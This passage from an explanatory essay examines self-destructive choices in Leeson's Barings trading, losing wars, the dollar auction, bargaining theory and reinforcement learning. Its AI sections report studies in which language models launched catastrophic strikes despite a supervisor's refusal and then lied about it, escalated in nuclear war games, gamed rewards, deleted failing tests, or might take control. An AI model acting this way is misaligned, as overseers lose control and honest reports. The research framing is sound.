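The official British inquiry worked out how the hidden losses grew. The Chancellor of the Exchequer gave Parliament the main figures (Hansard, 1995), and the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) adds the cost of closing Leeson's remaining positions.

| Date | Total hidden losses |
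|---|---|
| End of 1993 | More than £20 million |
| End of 1994 | More than £200 million |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million |
| After closing all positions | £927 million |

The Barings group had capital of about £350 million, so it might have survived if someone had discovered the losses at the end of 1994.

Leeson increased his bets when he lost. The simplest version of this strategy is to bet 1 on an even chance, double the bet after each loss, and stop at the first win. That win recovers the earlier losses and leaves the gambler 1 ahead. Someone who can afford ten bets has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing them all, but would then be down 1,023. The average gain is zero, but the gambler nearly always wins and may look very skilful. Brown and Steenbeek warn that a trader like this may be given more and more money before the inevitable disaster.

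The strategy worked at first. In July 1993 Leeson turned a £6 million loss into a profit, and he had recovered all his losses up to that October. In early 1995 he was betting mainly that Japanese shares would rise, but they fell, especially after an earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January. Daily records of his last month show that he bought more as his losses grew, and sold a little only when he was ahead. By the end, he held 49% of all outstanding share-index contracts due in March.

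Brown and Steenbeek also looked for signs of doubling in the market as a whole. In the months before the collapse, trading in share-index futures in Singapore rose after days when prices had moved against Leeson. They found no such pattern for government bond futures, although he had a large losing position in those too. The records of his own trades are better evidence, but they cover only a few weeks.

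He also had to hide the size of his positions, because the exchange demanded a deposit for every contract. In one example, a client has sold 30,000 contracts and Leeson's secret account, 88888, has bought 27,000, so the exchange requires deposits on 57,000. If Leeson records a fictitious sale of 26,000 contracts from account 88888, the exchange requires deposits on only 5,000. He can reverse the false entry the next morning.

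According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, at one point in early February Leeson had won back everything he had lost since the start of the year. Most of the year's net losses came in the last two weeks of February, and a quarter of the bank's eventual gross losses came on a single day. Brown and Steenbeek report that if Barings had stopped him at the end of January, it would have lost about a quarter as much in total and could probably have absorbed the loss.

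Leeson's reasons for continuing probably changed over time. When he recovered his losses in July 1993, he could have closed the account and nobody would have known. He later said that he was using it again the following Monday and that it became an addiction. Returning to it is hard to justify by any goal he is likely to have had. By the end of 1994, though, he was in much the same position as the owners of an insolvent bank. Confessing would have ended his career and might have sent him to prison, while losing even more would not have made his position much worse. The Independent reported that he was also due a £450,000 bonus for that year. This explanation is partly guesswork, since the inquiry could not determine his motives and his memoir may be unreliable.

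Nothing Barings itself could gain from Leeson's gambling justified the risk, and its managers could have stopped him with basic checks. In 1994 the bank's own auditors recommended that he stop keeping the records of his own trades, but he continued. According to Hansard, managers also did not ask why the bank was apparently lending clients more than £300 million when those clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. Brown and Steenbeek mention other researchers' suggestion that managers may have known about his bets and let him continue as their only hope. The inquiry instead blamed confusion and poor controls. If the inquiry was right, the managers' failure was self-defeating, because they could easily have worked out that something was wrong.

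### Leaders who prolong losing wars

The leader of a country at war may face a choice like Leeson's. Suppose that if the country ends a losing war now, it will lose 10 units of value and its president will be forced out of office. Fighting for another year has a 20% chance of avoiding that loss and keeping the president in office, and an 80% chance of raising the loss to 30. The country's expected loss from fighting on is 0.8 × 30, or 24, so it should make peace. But a president who cares only about staying in office should fight on, because that is the only chance of doing so.

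Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, explain why it is difficult for voters to stop leaders from prolonging losing wars. Voters could avoid the problem by judging leaders on whether their decisions were wise, but a leader usually knows much more than the public about a foreign conflict, so voters have to judge by the result. Removing leaders who lose wars discourages them from starting reckless ones, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to keep fighting, and it can punish a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky. If voters promised to forgive anyone who ended a losing war, starting one would be less risky for leaders.

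Downs and Rocke's mathematical model shows that leaders could have this incentive, but not how often they act on it. The political scientist Hein Goemans looked for evidence in *War and Punishment* (2000). He argued that leaders also consider what will happen to them after losing power. An elected leader who loses a war will probably lose office but can usually retire safely. A dictator with a strong police force may survive a modest defeat. Goemans expected the most dangerous leaders to be those in between, who repress some of their people but not enough to be secure. Even a modest defeat may lead to their exile, imprisonment or death, so a much worse defeat adds little to their personal risk.

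His main example was Germany in the First World War. Its leaders continued to demand large gains as their prospects worsened, because they feared that a disappointing peace would bring revolution at home. In February 1917 they resumed sinking merchant ships without warning, a practice they had restricted after American protests, although they knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. But naval planners had also predicted that the campaign would force Britain to make peace within months. If the leaders believed this prediction, they may have been mistaken rather than knowingly sacrificing their country to save themselves. Governments can also fight on because they do not trust the enemy to keep a peace agreement, which is a problem between states rather than between a leader and the public.

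### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and depended on the United States for about four-fifths of its oil. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off the oil. Japan's reserves would last about two years at most. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China, but the Japanese army refused. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began to seize the oilfields of Southeast Asia. Its leaders hoped to win quickly, defend what they had taken and negotiate a peace. Instead, Japan lost its whole empire, and about three million Japanese people died in the wars of 1937 to 1945.

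Japan's decision to fight the United States looks self-defeating, because its leaders knew that American industry was far larger than their own. In the summer of 1941 a government research institute had simulated the war and concluded that Japan would lose. The leaders also reasoned like people who chase losses. Hideki Tojo, the army minister who became prime minister that October, argued that withdrawing from China would waste the sacrifices of the soldiers who had died there, though those deaths were a sunk cost. The leaders also seem to have counted the occupied territory as already theirs, so giving it up felt like a loss.

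Others see the attack as a deliberate gamble to avoid decline. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) that Japan's leaders chose between two very unattractive options after long debate. Their oil was running out and the United States was building a much larger navy, so their chances in a war would worsen every month. If they were going to fight at all, it made sense to do so soon.

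This explains why they did not wait, but not why they chose war over withdrawal. That choice depended on how much they valued the peaceful alternative, as it did for the misaligned AI that could either cooperate or try to take control. If defeat was worth nothing to them and withdrawal was worth a tenth as much as success, any chance of winning above one in ten was enough to favor war. If withdrawal was worth more than half as much as success, they needed better than even odds. Japan's later prosperity suggests that most of its people could have lived well without an empire. But the generals wanted to keep the empire and the army's standing, so they might have placed a very low value on withdrawal. They may also have feared for their lives, since army and navy officers had murdered several leading politicians in the 1930s.

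The plan depended on the doubtful assumption that the United States would negotiate after a surprise attack on its fleet. Japan's leaders had little evidence for this and did not test it seriously. The war was a disaster for the Japanese public and probably a poor gamble even by the leaders' own standards, but the oil shortage was real and they had no painless alternative.

### Firms that become more careful

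Companies close to bankruptcy do not always take more risks, even when they have little to lose. The economist Joshua Rauh studied the pension plans of American companies in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management* (2009). A weak company whose plan is short of money might be tempted to put the plan's assets into shares, because a government insurer will cover much of the shortfall if the company fails. But Rauh found that companies with weak credit ratings and poorly funded plans put more of their plans' assets into safe investments such as government bonds and cash, and less into shares, than companies with strong ratings and well-funded plans. The same company also tended to become more cautious as its position worsened.

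In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016), Erik Gilje studied oil and gas companies, which can either explore new areas or drill near reserves they have already found. Exploration is riskier because more of the wells are dry. Gilje found that companies explored less as they approached financial distress. The reduction was greatest among those that relied on bank loans or had to repay their debts soon.

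Lenders help explain the difference between these firms and the thrifts. Bank loans often come with *covenants*, conditions such as a maximum level of debt, and a company that breaks them may have to repay early or accept new restrictions. A bank has a reason to enforce covenants because its own money is at stake, whereas the thrifts' insured depositors had no such reason to monitor how their money was used. The regulators who should have protected the insurance fund were short of staff and under political pressure. Barings did have its own money at stake, but nobody there was checking how it was used.

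Managers may also have more to lose than shareholders, who can own shares in many companies. A manager usually has only one job and may find it hard to get another after a bankruptcy. A company that loses money on its pension investments may also have to pay more into the plan when it can least afford to.

A firm's incentive to gamble also depends on how much trouble it is in. In the earlier banking example, the owners gained from a bad bet only when the bank's assets were below about 117, against debts of 100. Many distressed companies still have a business worth saving, so they have good reason to protect it. The evidence on pensions and drilling shows that distress does not usually make firms reckless, but it is therefore a weaker guide to what the owners of a deeply insolvent bank will do without supervision.

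### Making regulators act early

The thrift crisis suggests that regulators should step in while a bank's owners still have something to lose. In 1984 the thrifts' regulator restricted the growth of thrifts with too little capital and required others to get permission to grow by more than 25% a year. The industry's growth fell from nearly 20% in 1984 to less than 10% in 1985. But the regulator could not afford to close the thrifts that were already insolvent.

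In 1991 Congress went further and required regulators to take *prompt corrective action*. As a bank's capital falls, regulators must restrict its growth and payments to shareholders, and demand a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible capital falls to 2% of its assets, they must normally close it or take control within 90 days, although they can allow more time. The rules are meant to stop owners from gambling and regulators from delaying in the hope that the bank will recover.

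In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the banks that had got into trouble during the financial crisis. Every bank that went through this process because of falling capital and then failed cost the insurance fund money. As a share of assets, the losses were similar to those at failed banks that had not gone through it. The rules did not achieve their main aim of protecting the fund, though losses might have been even larger without them.

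Reported capital is a proxy for a bank's health that often lags behind it, because a bank may not record a loss until long after it has made the bad loan. Silicon Valley Bank still met the highest capital standard shortly before it failed in 2023, because accounting rules let it leave out most of its bond losses from rising interest rates. The thrifts of 1980 had run into trouble in much the same way. Counting such losses immediately would force regulators to act sooner, but it could also make them close banks that would have recovered, as many thrifts did when interest rates fell in 1983.

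## How can several capable agents destroy what they all want?

Several capable agents can together destroy much of what they are competing for, though each makes a sensible choice given what it expects the others to do. This can happen even when each agent bears its own losses. In other cases, the owners of a bank or the leaders of a country may profit from a decision that ruins it.

### The dollar auction

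*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes a party game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. Suppose bids rise in steps of five cents and only two people are still bidding. The one who is behind can stop or bid again.

| Own bid | Rival's bid | Result of stopping | Next bid | Result if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
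| $0.05 | $0.10 | −$0.05 | $0.15 | +$0.85 |
| $0.45 | $0.50 | −$0.45 | $0.55 | +$0.45 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | −$0.95 | $1.05 | −$0.05 |
| $1.00 | $1.05 | −$1.00 | $1.10 | −$0.10 |
| $2.95 | $3.00 | −$2.95 | $3.05 | −$2.05 |

The bidder at 95 cents loses 95 cents by stopping, but only five cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. The rival, now behind at $1.00, would rather win at $1.10 and lose ten cents than stop and lose a dollar. In every row, winning with the next bid leaves the bidder 90 cents better off than stopping. If the rival bids again, the bidder can still stop and will have lost only ten cents more. Bidding again is therefore worth it whenever the rival has more than a 10% chance of giving up.

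The bidder ignores the money already lost and compares another ten cents with a chance of winning a dollar, so this is not the sunk-cost mistake. The loss comes from two people reasoning this way at once. They could have stopped after a single five-cent bid and shared the other 95 cents.

*Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) quotes Shubik's report that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon. He thought the logic of the game would lead bidders to pay more than the dollar was worth. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) proved that this can't happen on average if every bidder correctly anticipates how the others will play. In one case where they do, the bidder who is behind bids again 90% of the time. The other bidder then has exactly a 10% chance of winning with each bid, so bidding and stopping are equally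 good. On average, the bidding uses up everything the two could have gained.

Ødegaard and Zheng also found a pattern in which nobody answers an opening bid of five cents, because everyone expects to gain nothing from a bidding war. Many patterns in between are possible, and bidders have no way to agree on one. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the observed escalation may simply be a failure to coordinate, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. If both bidders continued 90% of the time, total payments would reach $3 in only about 5% of the auctions that got past the first bid. Shubik recommended playing when spirits were high, and if his guests regularly paid that much, some of them were probably making mistakes.

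### Why two countries should prefer a deal to a war

War also destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders do not agree on the likely result and avoid the losses of fighting.

Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with a probability of 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5, to A, and 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3, to B. B will therefore give up as much as 0.7 to avoid a war, and A will accept anything above 0.5. Every split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both of them than fighting. If p is A's chance of winning, cA and cB are the two sides' costs, and x is A's share, both prefer a deal when

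p − cA < x < p + cB

The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses from war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. A country's hope of gaining from a war also does not explain why it fights, because it could gain more from a deal within the range. If A now holds only 0.3 of the territory, it would gain from war, but it would gain more from a deal giving it 0.6.

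Fearon treats each country as a single agent, which leaves out leaders who gamble with their country to save themselves. He also assumes that neither side likes risk. Suppose instead that A needs at least 80% of the territory to achieve its goal, and B will not give up that much because fighting is worth more to B than the remaining 20%. A may then prefer a 60% chance of winning everything to any split B would accept.

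### Why bargaining can still fail

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is 0.5, A will demand at least 0.7 and B will offer at most 0.6. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree on the odds, so if they disagree, at least one side knows something the other does not. They could share what they know, but a weak country has a reason to pretend to be strong, and a strong one may not want to reveal its secret weapons or plans. Each side therefore has reason to doubt what the other tells it.

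A country may also risk war knowingly. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. War is worth 0.7 to a strong A and 0.3 to a weak one. B can offer 0.7, which A will accept in either case, and keep 0.3. If B offers 0.3 instead, a weak A will accept, leaving B with 0.7, but a strong A will fight, leaving B with an expected 0.1. The low offer is worth 0.4 to B on average, compared with 0.3 for the high offer, so B makes the low offer, despite a 50% chance of causing a war when some settlement would have left both sides better off.

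Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that hidden information poorly explains long wars, since after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength. Yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. He also notes that Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted.

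Powell puts more weight on the inability to make binding promises, which matters most when power is shifting quickly. Suppose the territory is worth 1 a year for the next ten years, and each side loses 1 if they go to war. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will fall to 0.2 next year. If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5. B could give A all of this year's value to keep the peace, but from next year B could expect 0.8 × 9 − 1, or 6.2, from a war, so it would give up at most 2.8 of the remaining 9. A can therefore expect at most 1 + 2.8, or 3.8, from peace, so it attacks now.

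B would promise A a total of 5.5 to prevent this, and both would be better off if B kept the promise. But once B is strong, it will have no reason to keep it, and no court can force it to. Neither side has misjudged anything. This problem could also arise between people and AI systems, because AI capabilities are growing quickly and are hard to measure.

Some things are also hard to divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon doubts that this causes many wars by itself, because countries can add money or other concessions to a deal, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done to share out construction contracts. In the example above, a lottery that gave A the whole territory with a probability of 0.6 would offer each side the same odds as a war, without the losses from fighting. Powell points out that the loser of a lottery could still reject the result and fight,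 so this too is a problem of keeping promises.

### Threats that have to be believed

An agent may also destroy value because its willingness to do so is useful. Suppose a company tells a rival to leave a market worth 50, and threatens a price war that would cost the company 10 if the rival stays. If the rival has an 80% chance of giving in, the threat is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 10, or 38. But once the rival has refused, the price war would cost the company 10 and gain it nothing. A company that always did what was best from that point on would back down, and a rival that knew this would refuse to leave.

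The economist Thomas Schelling concluded that being obviously rational can be a disadvantage. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) stresses that a threat depends on the other side believing it will be carried out. An earlier article, *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), gives the example of a man who knocks on a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he is given $10, and who is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

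A calm person can get the same advantage by giving up the freedom to back down. In another of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller can believe that $16,000 is his final offer. Similarly, an old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. This looks cruel to the victims, but pirates have less reason to threaten people who cannot pay.

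Both sides may commit themselves at once. If the buyer mails a binding offer of $16,000 while the seller mails a binding demand for $19,000, the letters cross and there is no sale, though both would have gained from almost any price in between. Each commitment may have been a good bet given what its maker knew, in which case the lost sale was a losing gamble. If one of them could still have backed down with little loss but refused, that refusal might be self-defeating, unless it protected a reputation worth more than the sale.

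Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI could have reason to rewrite its own goals to get better at bargaining, making threats and resisting blackmail. The change would influence other agents only if they could see at least part of the new goals. Omohundro's agent that adopts a desire for revenge is a similar case.

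### Would advanced AIs fight each other?

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) introduces a series of essays on whether very capable AIs would avoid destructive conflicts. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton sets out the possible causes, building on those Fearon identified. Clifton assumes that the AIs maximize expected utility and counts a conflict as costly if all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome.

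More capable AIs could avoid much of the problem of hidden information. Two AIs could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report only what was necessary for a deal, so neither AI would have to reveal its weaknesses. Capable AIs might also be better at making binding promises. For example, they could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton calls this a "value handshake".

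These solutions might come too late, because an AI could become able to start a destructive conflict before it could inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. If Salib is right that aligning a successor is harder than improving one, this is quite likely. An AI that took time to make itself easier to inspect might also fall behind a rival that did not. Even very advanced AIs may be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run simulations of them that take a lot of computing power.

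Capability would not solve the problem of incompatible commitments. Two AIs could each commit to a demand before learning of the other's commitment, like the buyer and seller whose letters crossed. Being able to make firmer commitments does not prevent this and could make it worse. Clifton suggests conditional commitments as a partial remedy. Each AI could commit in advance to a second round of bargaining if their first demands clashed, and to a third if the second failed.

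A capable AI can also still prefer conflict. An AI that valued a rival's losses would accept fewer deals. For example, if developers kept whichever AI scored highest relative to its opponents, training could reward an AI for giving up one point to make a rival lose three. Clifton therefore recommends finding and removing training environments that encourage spite.

Another proposal would make threats less destructive by giving an AI a *surrogate goal*. The AI would respond to harmless threats, such as a threat to simulate clouds, just as it would to threats against what its overseers value. If a rival chose a harmless threat and carried it out, nobody would lose anything important. The proposal would fail if rivals did not believe the AI had the surrogate goal.

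This is theory, since nobody has observed a conflict between AGIs. But it shows that two AIs that never make mistakes could still ruin each other, and that small improvements in capability might increase the danger. For example, an AI whose threats became slightly more credible might make more of them, and so have to carry out more of them.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how today's language models behave in simulated conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could be different. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

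In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the list. When one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

In nine of the games there was no explicit deadline, and in the other 12 the scenario set one. The results were very different, as the records from games between different models show:

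| | No deadline (won–lost) | Deadline (won–lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude concluded that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won.

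A player that is behind when the deadline arrives is in much the same position as the traveller at the roulette table. Payne cannot be sure that the deadlines caused the change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and GPT-5.2's record covers only 12 games.

The models also took risks that they did not fully control. Each nuclear action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made it more extreme than the model had intended. Over ten such actions, the chance of at least one accident is between 40% and 80%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme attack or threat, and an accident escalated it. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had described its plan as controlled and strictly limited.

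It is hard to tell whether any of this was self-defeating. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further and decided the winner by territory, so escalating was often a sensible way to try to win. One side's gain was always the other's loss, which left little room for the kind of deal Fearon describes. The program also didn't specify exactly what the leaders should value. Many of their choices were terrible if they cared about keeping their people alive, but if they cared only about winning, GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without deadlines may have been the bigger mistake.

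The games suggest that the outcome depends on which agents play each other. In one crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. Two copies of Claude used them by turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7, although each rated the other's threats as highly credible. Agents that understand each other and believe each other's threats may still fight if each expects to gain by escalating first.

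### Does more reasoning help?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed!*, tested models one at a time rather than as rivals. They gave 12 models tasks such as resisting an invasion or stopping a pandemic, and another model reported what happened after each action. One available action was catastrophic, such as launching a nuclear strike. A model could ask its supervisor for permission to take the catastrophic action, but the supervisor always refused.

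In 4,800 simulations of up to 30 rounds each, most models took the catastrophic action at rates between 13% and 99%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused to launch a strike in the war scenarios. Most models launched strikes more often when the goal was to resist an invasion than to dominate other countries. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models treated a strike as more justified when it would prevent a loss. Another 9,600 simulations tested whether models that had taken the catastrophic action without asking would admit it, and many lied or blamed someone else.

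Among ordinary models, those with higher scores on a reasoning test tended to be safer. But *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored higher still and took the catastrophic action unusually often.

Longer reasoning can also make models less cooperative. Suppose four players each have 100 points, which they can keep or put into a shared pool. The organizer doubles the pool and divides it equally among the four. Each player finishes with 200 points if everyone contributes everything, and with 100 if nobody contributes. But a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, so keeping the points always gives that player a higher score.

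Li and Shirado (2025) gave OpenAI models a game of this kind in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. GPT-4o almost always contributed, while the reasoning model o1 did so only about a fifth of the time. In a single round, not contributing is the correct choice for a player who cares only about its own points. But when the game was repeated, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

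Cooperating can also be a mistake. Payne describes an earlier study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. OpenAI's models kept cooperating with opponents that took advantage of them, which proved disastrous, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. A group does best if its members can cooperate with each other without being exploited by outsiders, and agents don't learn to do that by reasoning about a single round.

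These experiments are weak evidence about how often models would cause real disasters. Xu and colleagues deliberately made it impossible to complete the task fully without doing harm, and on average three out of four actions ended badly. The models had nothing real to lose, and may have treated the crises as fiction or imitated what they had read about the Cold War. Newer models have since replaced all those tested. People also behave differently in war games than in real crises, but Payne cites a study in which language models were much more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated US-China conflict. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more informative than the exact rates, because anyone who tested it only without deadlines would have concluded it was cautious.

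## Why do reinforcement learning agents sometimes choose ruin?

An agent can also choose ruin when it has no rival. In reinforcement learning, the designer may have set the rewards so that ruin scores best. The agent may also fail to predict a loss, or optimize a proxy so far that it no longer reflects the real goal. Better optimization fixes some of these failures and makes others worse.

### When jumping into a pit is the best option

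A reinforcement learning agent receives rewards, which can be negative, and their sum is its *return*. A perfect learner maximizes the expected return. Designers often split a task into *episodes*, such as single games. An episode ends when the agent wins, dies or runs out of time, and the agent gets no rewards after that.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step, which its designer hopes will make it hurry. A goal worth 10 points is 20 steps away, and a pit that subtracts 5 points is one step away. Reaching either one ends the episode.

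Walking to the goal: 10 − 20 = −10

Jumping into the pit: −5 − 1 = −6

A perfect learner therefore jumps into the pit, but a weaker one that had never tried jumping might keep walking to the goal. The designer would then not notice the flaw in the rewards.

Designers often use *discounting* too, which gives later rewards less weight. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, walking to the goal is worth about −7.4, and standing still forever is worth −10. Jumping is still worth −6. Discounting shrinks the prize at the end more than it shrinks the penalties for the steps leading to it.

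The designer can fix the problem by changing the reward for ending the episode. Without discounting, the robot will walk to the goal if the penalty for the pit is more than 9 points, or if the goal is worth more than 14. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step can also change the robot's choice, because one route is much longer. If each step earns c extra points, walking to the goal is worth −10 + 20c and jumping is worth −6 + c, so the goal is better once c is above 4/19, or about 0.21. But if c is more than 1, the robot gains points on every step, and it does better by wandering forever than by reaching the goal.

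The robot that jumps into the pit is meeting its own goal, as was the software agent that deleted failing tests. Better optimization makes this problem worse, because a stronger learner is more likely to find the pit and jump into it every time.

Some trained agents have behaved much like the robot. In a student project that spread on Chinese social media in 2021, simulated wolves gained 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 for hitting a boulder and 0.1 for every second. After long training, the wolves often ran into a boulder to end the game. This made sense for a wolf that would otherwise hunt for more than ten seconds and catch nothing. But a wolf that could catch a sheep within a minute would have gained at least 4 points, so in this case a better hunter would have had no reason to crash.

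William Saunders and colleagues reported in 2017 that an agent playing the Atari game *Road Runner* deliberately died near the end of the first level instead of going on to the second. By contrast, Tom Murphy's 2013 program for playing Nintendo games avoided losing at *Tetris*, but only by giving up any chance of progress. It stacked the blocks badly, then paused the game just before losing and left it paused.

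### An ideal agent that seeks its own death

The choice of rewards matters even for an agent with unlimited intelligence. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, Hutter's earlier mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates these weights as it learns. It then chooses the action with the highest expected return.

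Martin and colleagues define an agent's death as the point when it stops receiving observations and rewards. Suppose AIXI's model of the world gives the only two possible observations chances of 60% and 30%. They interpret the missing 10% as the chance of death. They prove that the agent treats death exactly like a state it can never leave, where the reward is always zero.

Death is therefore bad for the agent if its other rewards are above zero and good if they are below. An agent that gets 0.9 at every step will avoid certain death. If its designer subtracts 1 from each of these rewards, the agent gets −0.1 at every step and will choose certain death whenever it can. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally makes no difference in a task that never ends, but it does here because the reward for being dead stays at zero.

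Martin and colleagues prove this for AIμ, a version of the agent that knows exactly how its environment works. More knowledge or better planning would not change its choice, because death is the best option under its rewards.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous the world is, but it can never learn from its own death. Suppose it starts by thinking it is equally likely to be in a world where every step carries a 10% risk of death or one where no step carries any. If it survives 20 steps, it will put the chance that it is in the dangerous world at only 11%, even if it is. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the risk on the path it follows eventually approaches zero, whatever the true risk. AIXI may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, provided it has never jumped off one and survived. Better optimization would not remove this overconfidence, because it does not come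 from poor reasoning.

They also suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An AI that preferred death might destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of continuing to improve. But they warn that such an AI would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

### Losses beyond the horizon

Game programs sometimes lose pieces needlessly because they don't search far enough ahead. A chess program compares moves by following the game for a number of turns and scoring the positions it reaches. In 1973 the computer scientist Hans Berliner described how a program that searches only a fixed number of turns ahead can score a delayed loss as if it had been avoided. He called this the *horizon effect*.

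Suppose a chess program searches four turns ahead, counting each player's turns separately. Its opponent is about to trap its bishop and will capture it on the fourth turn. A bishop is worth about three pawns, so the program calculates a loss of 3. But it can also offer two pawns, one at a time, in ways that force the opponent to take them. If it offers one now, the opponent will not capture the bishop until the sixth turn, which is beyond its search, so it calculates a loss of only 1. On its next turn, the bishop is again four turns from capture, so the program offers the second pawn. It eventually loses both pawns and the bishop, a total of 5, when it could have lost only 3.

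This is self-defeating, and better optimization helps. A program that searched eight turns ahead would find that giving up both pawns does not save the bishop. But it could still make the same mistake about a more distant loss, so chess programs usually search beyond their normal limit when a capture is pending.

Language model agents can have a related problem. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents that score each step separately make early commitments they cannot undo. For example, an agent might choose a path that offers 2 points now and nothing later over one that offers 1 point now and 10 later. Comparing more paths does not help if the agent still judges each one by its next step. Looking one step further ahead would reveal the better path in this example, and the study found that doing so avoids some traps that defeat every method that scores steps separately.

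### AlphaGo's fourth game

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, won its first three games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. But Lee played a brilliant move 78, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake and resigned after 180 moves.

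AlphaGo searched possible continuations and used a *value network* to estimate its chance of winning from each position. Demis Hassabis, who led the team, said that this estimate was still about 70% at move 79 and collapsed only at move 87, according to WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016). AlphaGo had estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would play move 78, so it may have barely examined the moves that could follow. A better search or a more accurate value network could have prevented this mistake.

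AlphaGo then played several moves that looked pointless, including threats that any professional would answer. One explanation is that it maximized only its chance of winning, so losing by 50 points was no worse than losing by half a point. This is a threshold goal, like the traveller's bus fare. Suppose a solid move gives a 2% chance of winning and otherwise loses by 3 points, while a crude trap gives a 3% chance and otherwise loses by 40. A program with this goal will set the trap. The same goal can make a program give up points when it is ahead. MIT Technology Review's *Go Master Salvages a Victory* quotes the website Go Game Guru as saying that AlphaGo managed risk more precisely than humans and was "completely happy to accept losses".

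But this does not fully explain the weak moves. Lee was very unlikely to miss an obvious threat, and some of AlphaGo's moves wasted threats that it might have needed later, so they probably reduced its chance of winning as well. The program may have overestimated how often its opponent would fail to reply. The horizon effect may also have contributed, since each forced reply delayed the bad outcome and could put it beyond the reach of the program's search.

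A stronger program would set better traps, but it would still gain nothing by losing by a smaller margin unless its designers changed its goal. KataGo, a later Go program, gives some weight to the final score as well as to winning.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

Nobody can write an exact formula for a good answer to every question, so developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores are a proxy for what people want.

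Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how far this can go. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its choices. As they optimized harder against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. Their formula for reinforcement learning was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

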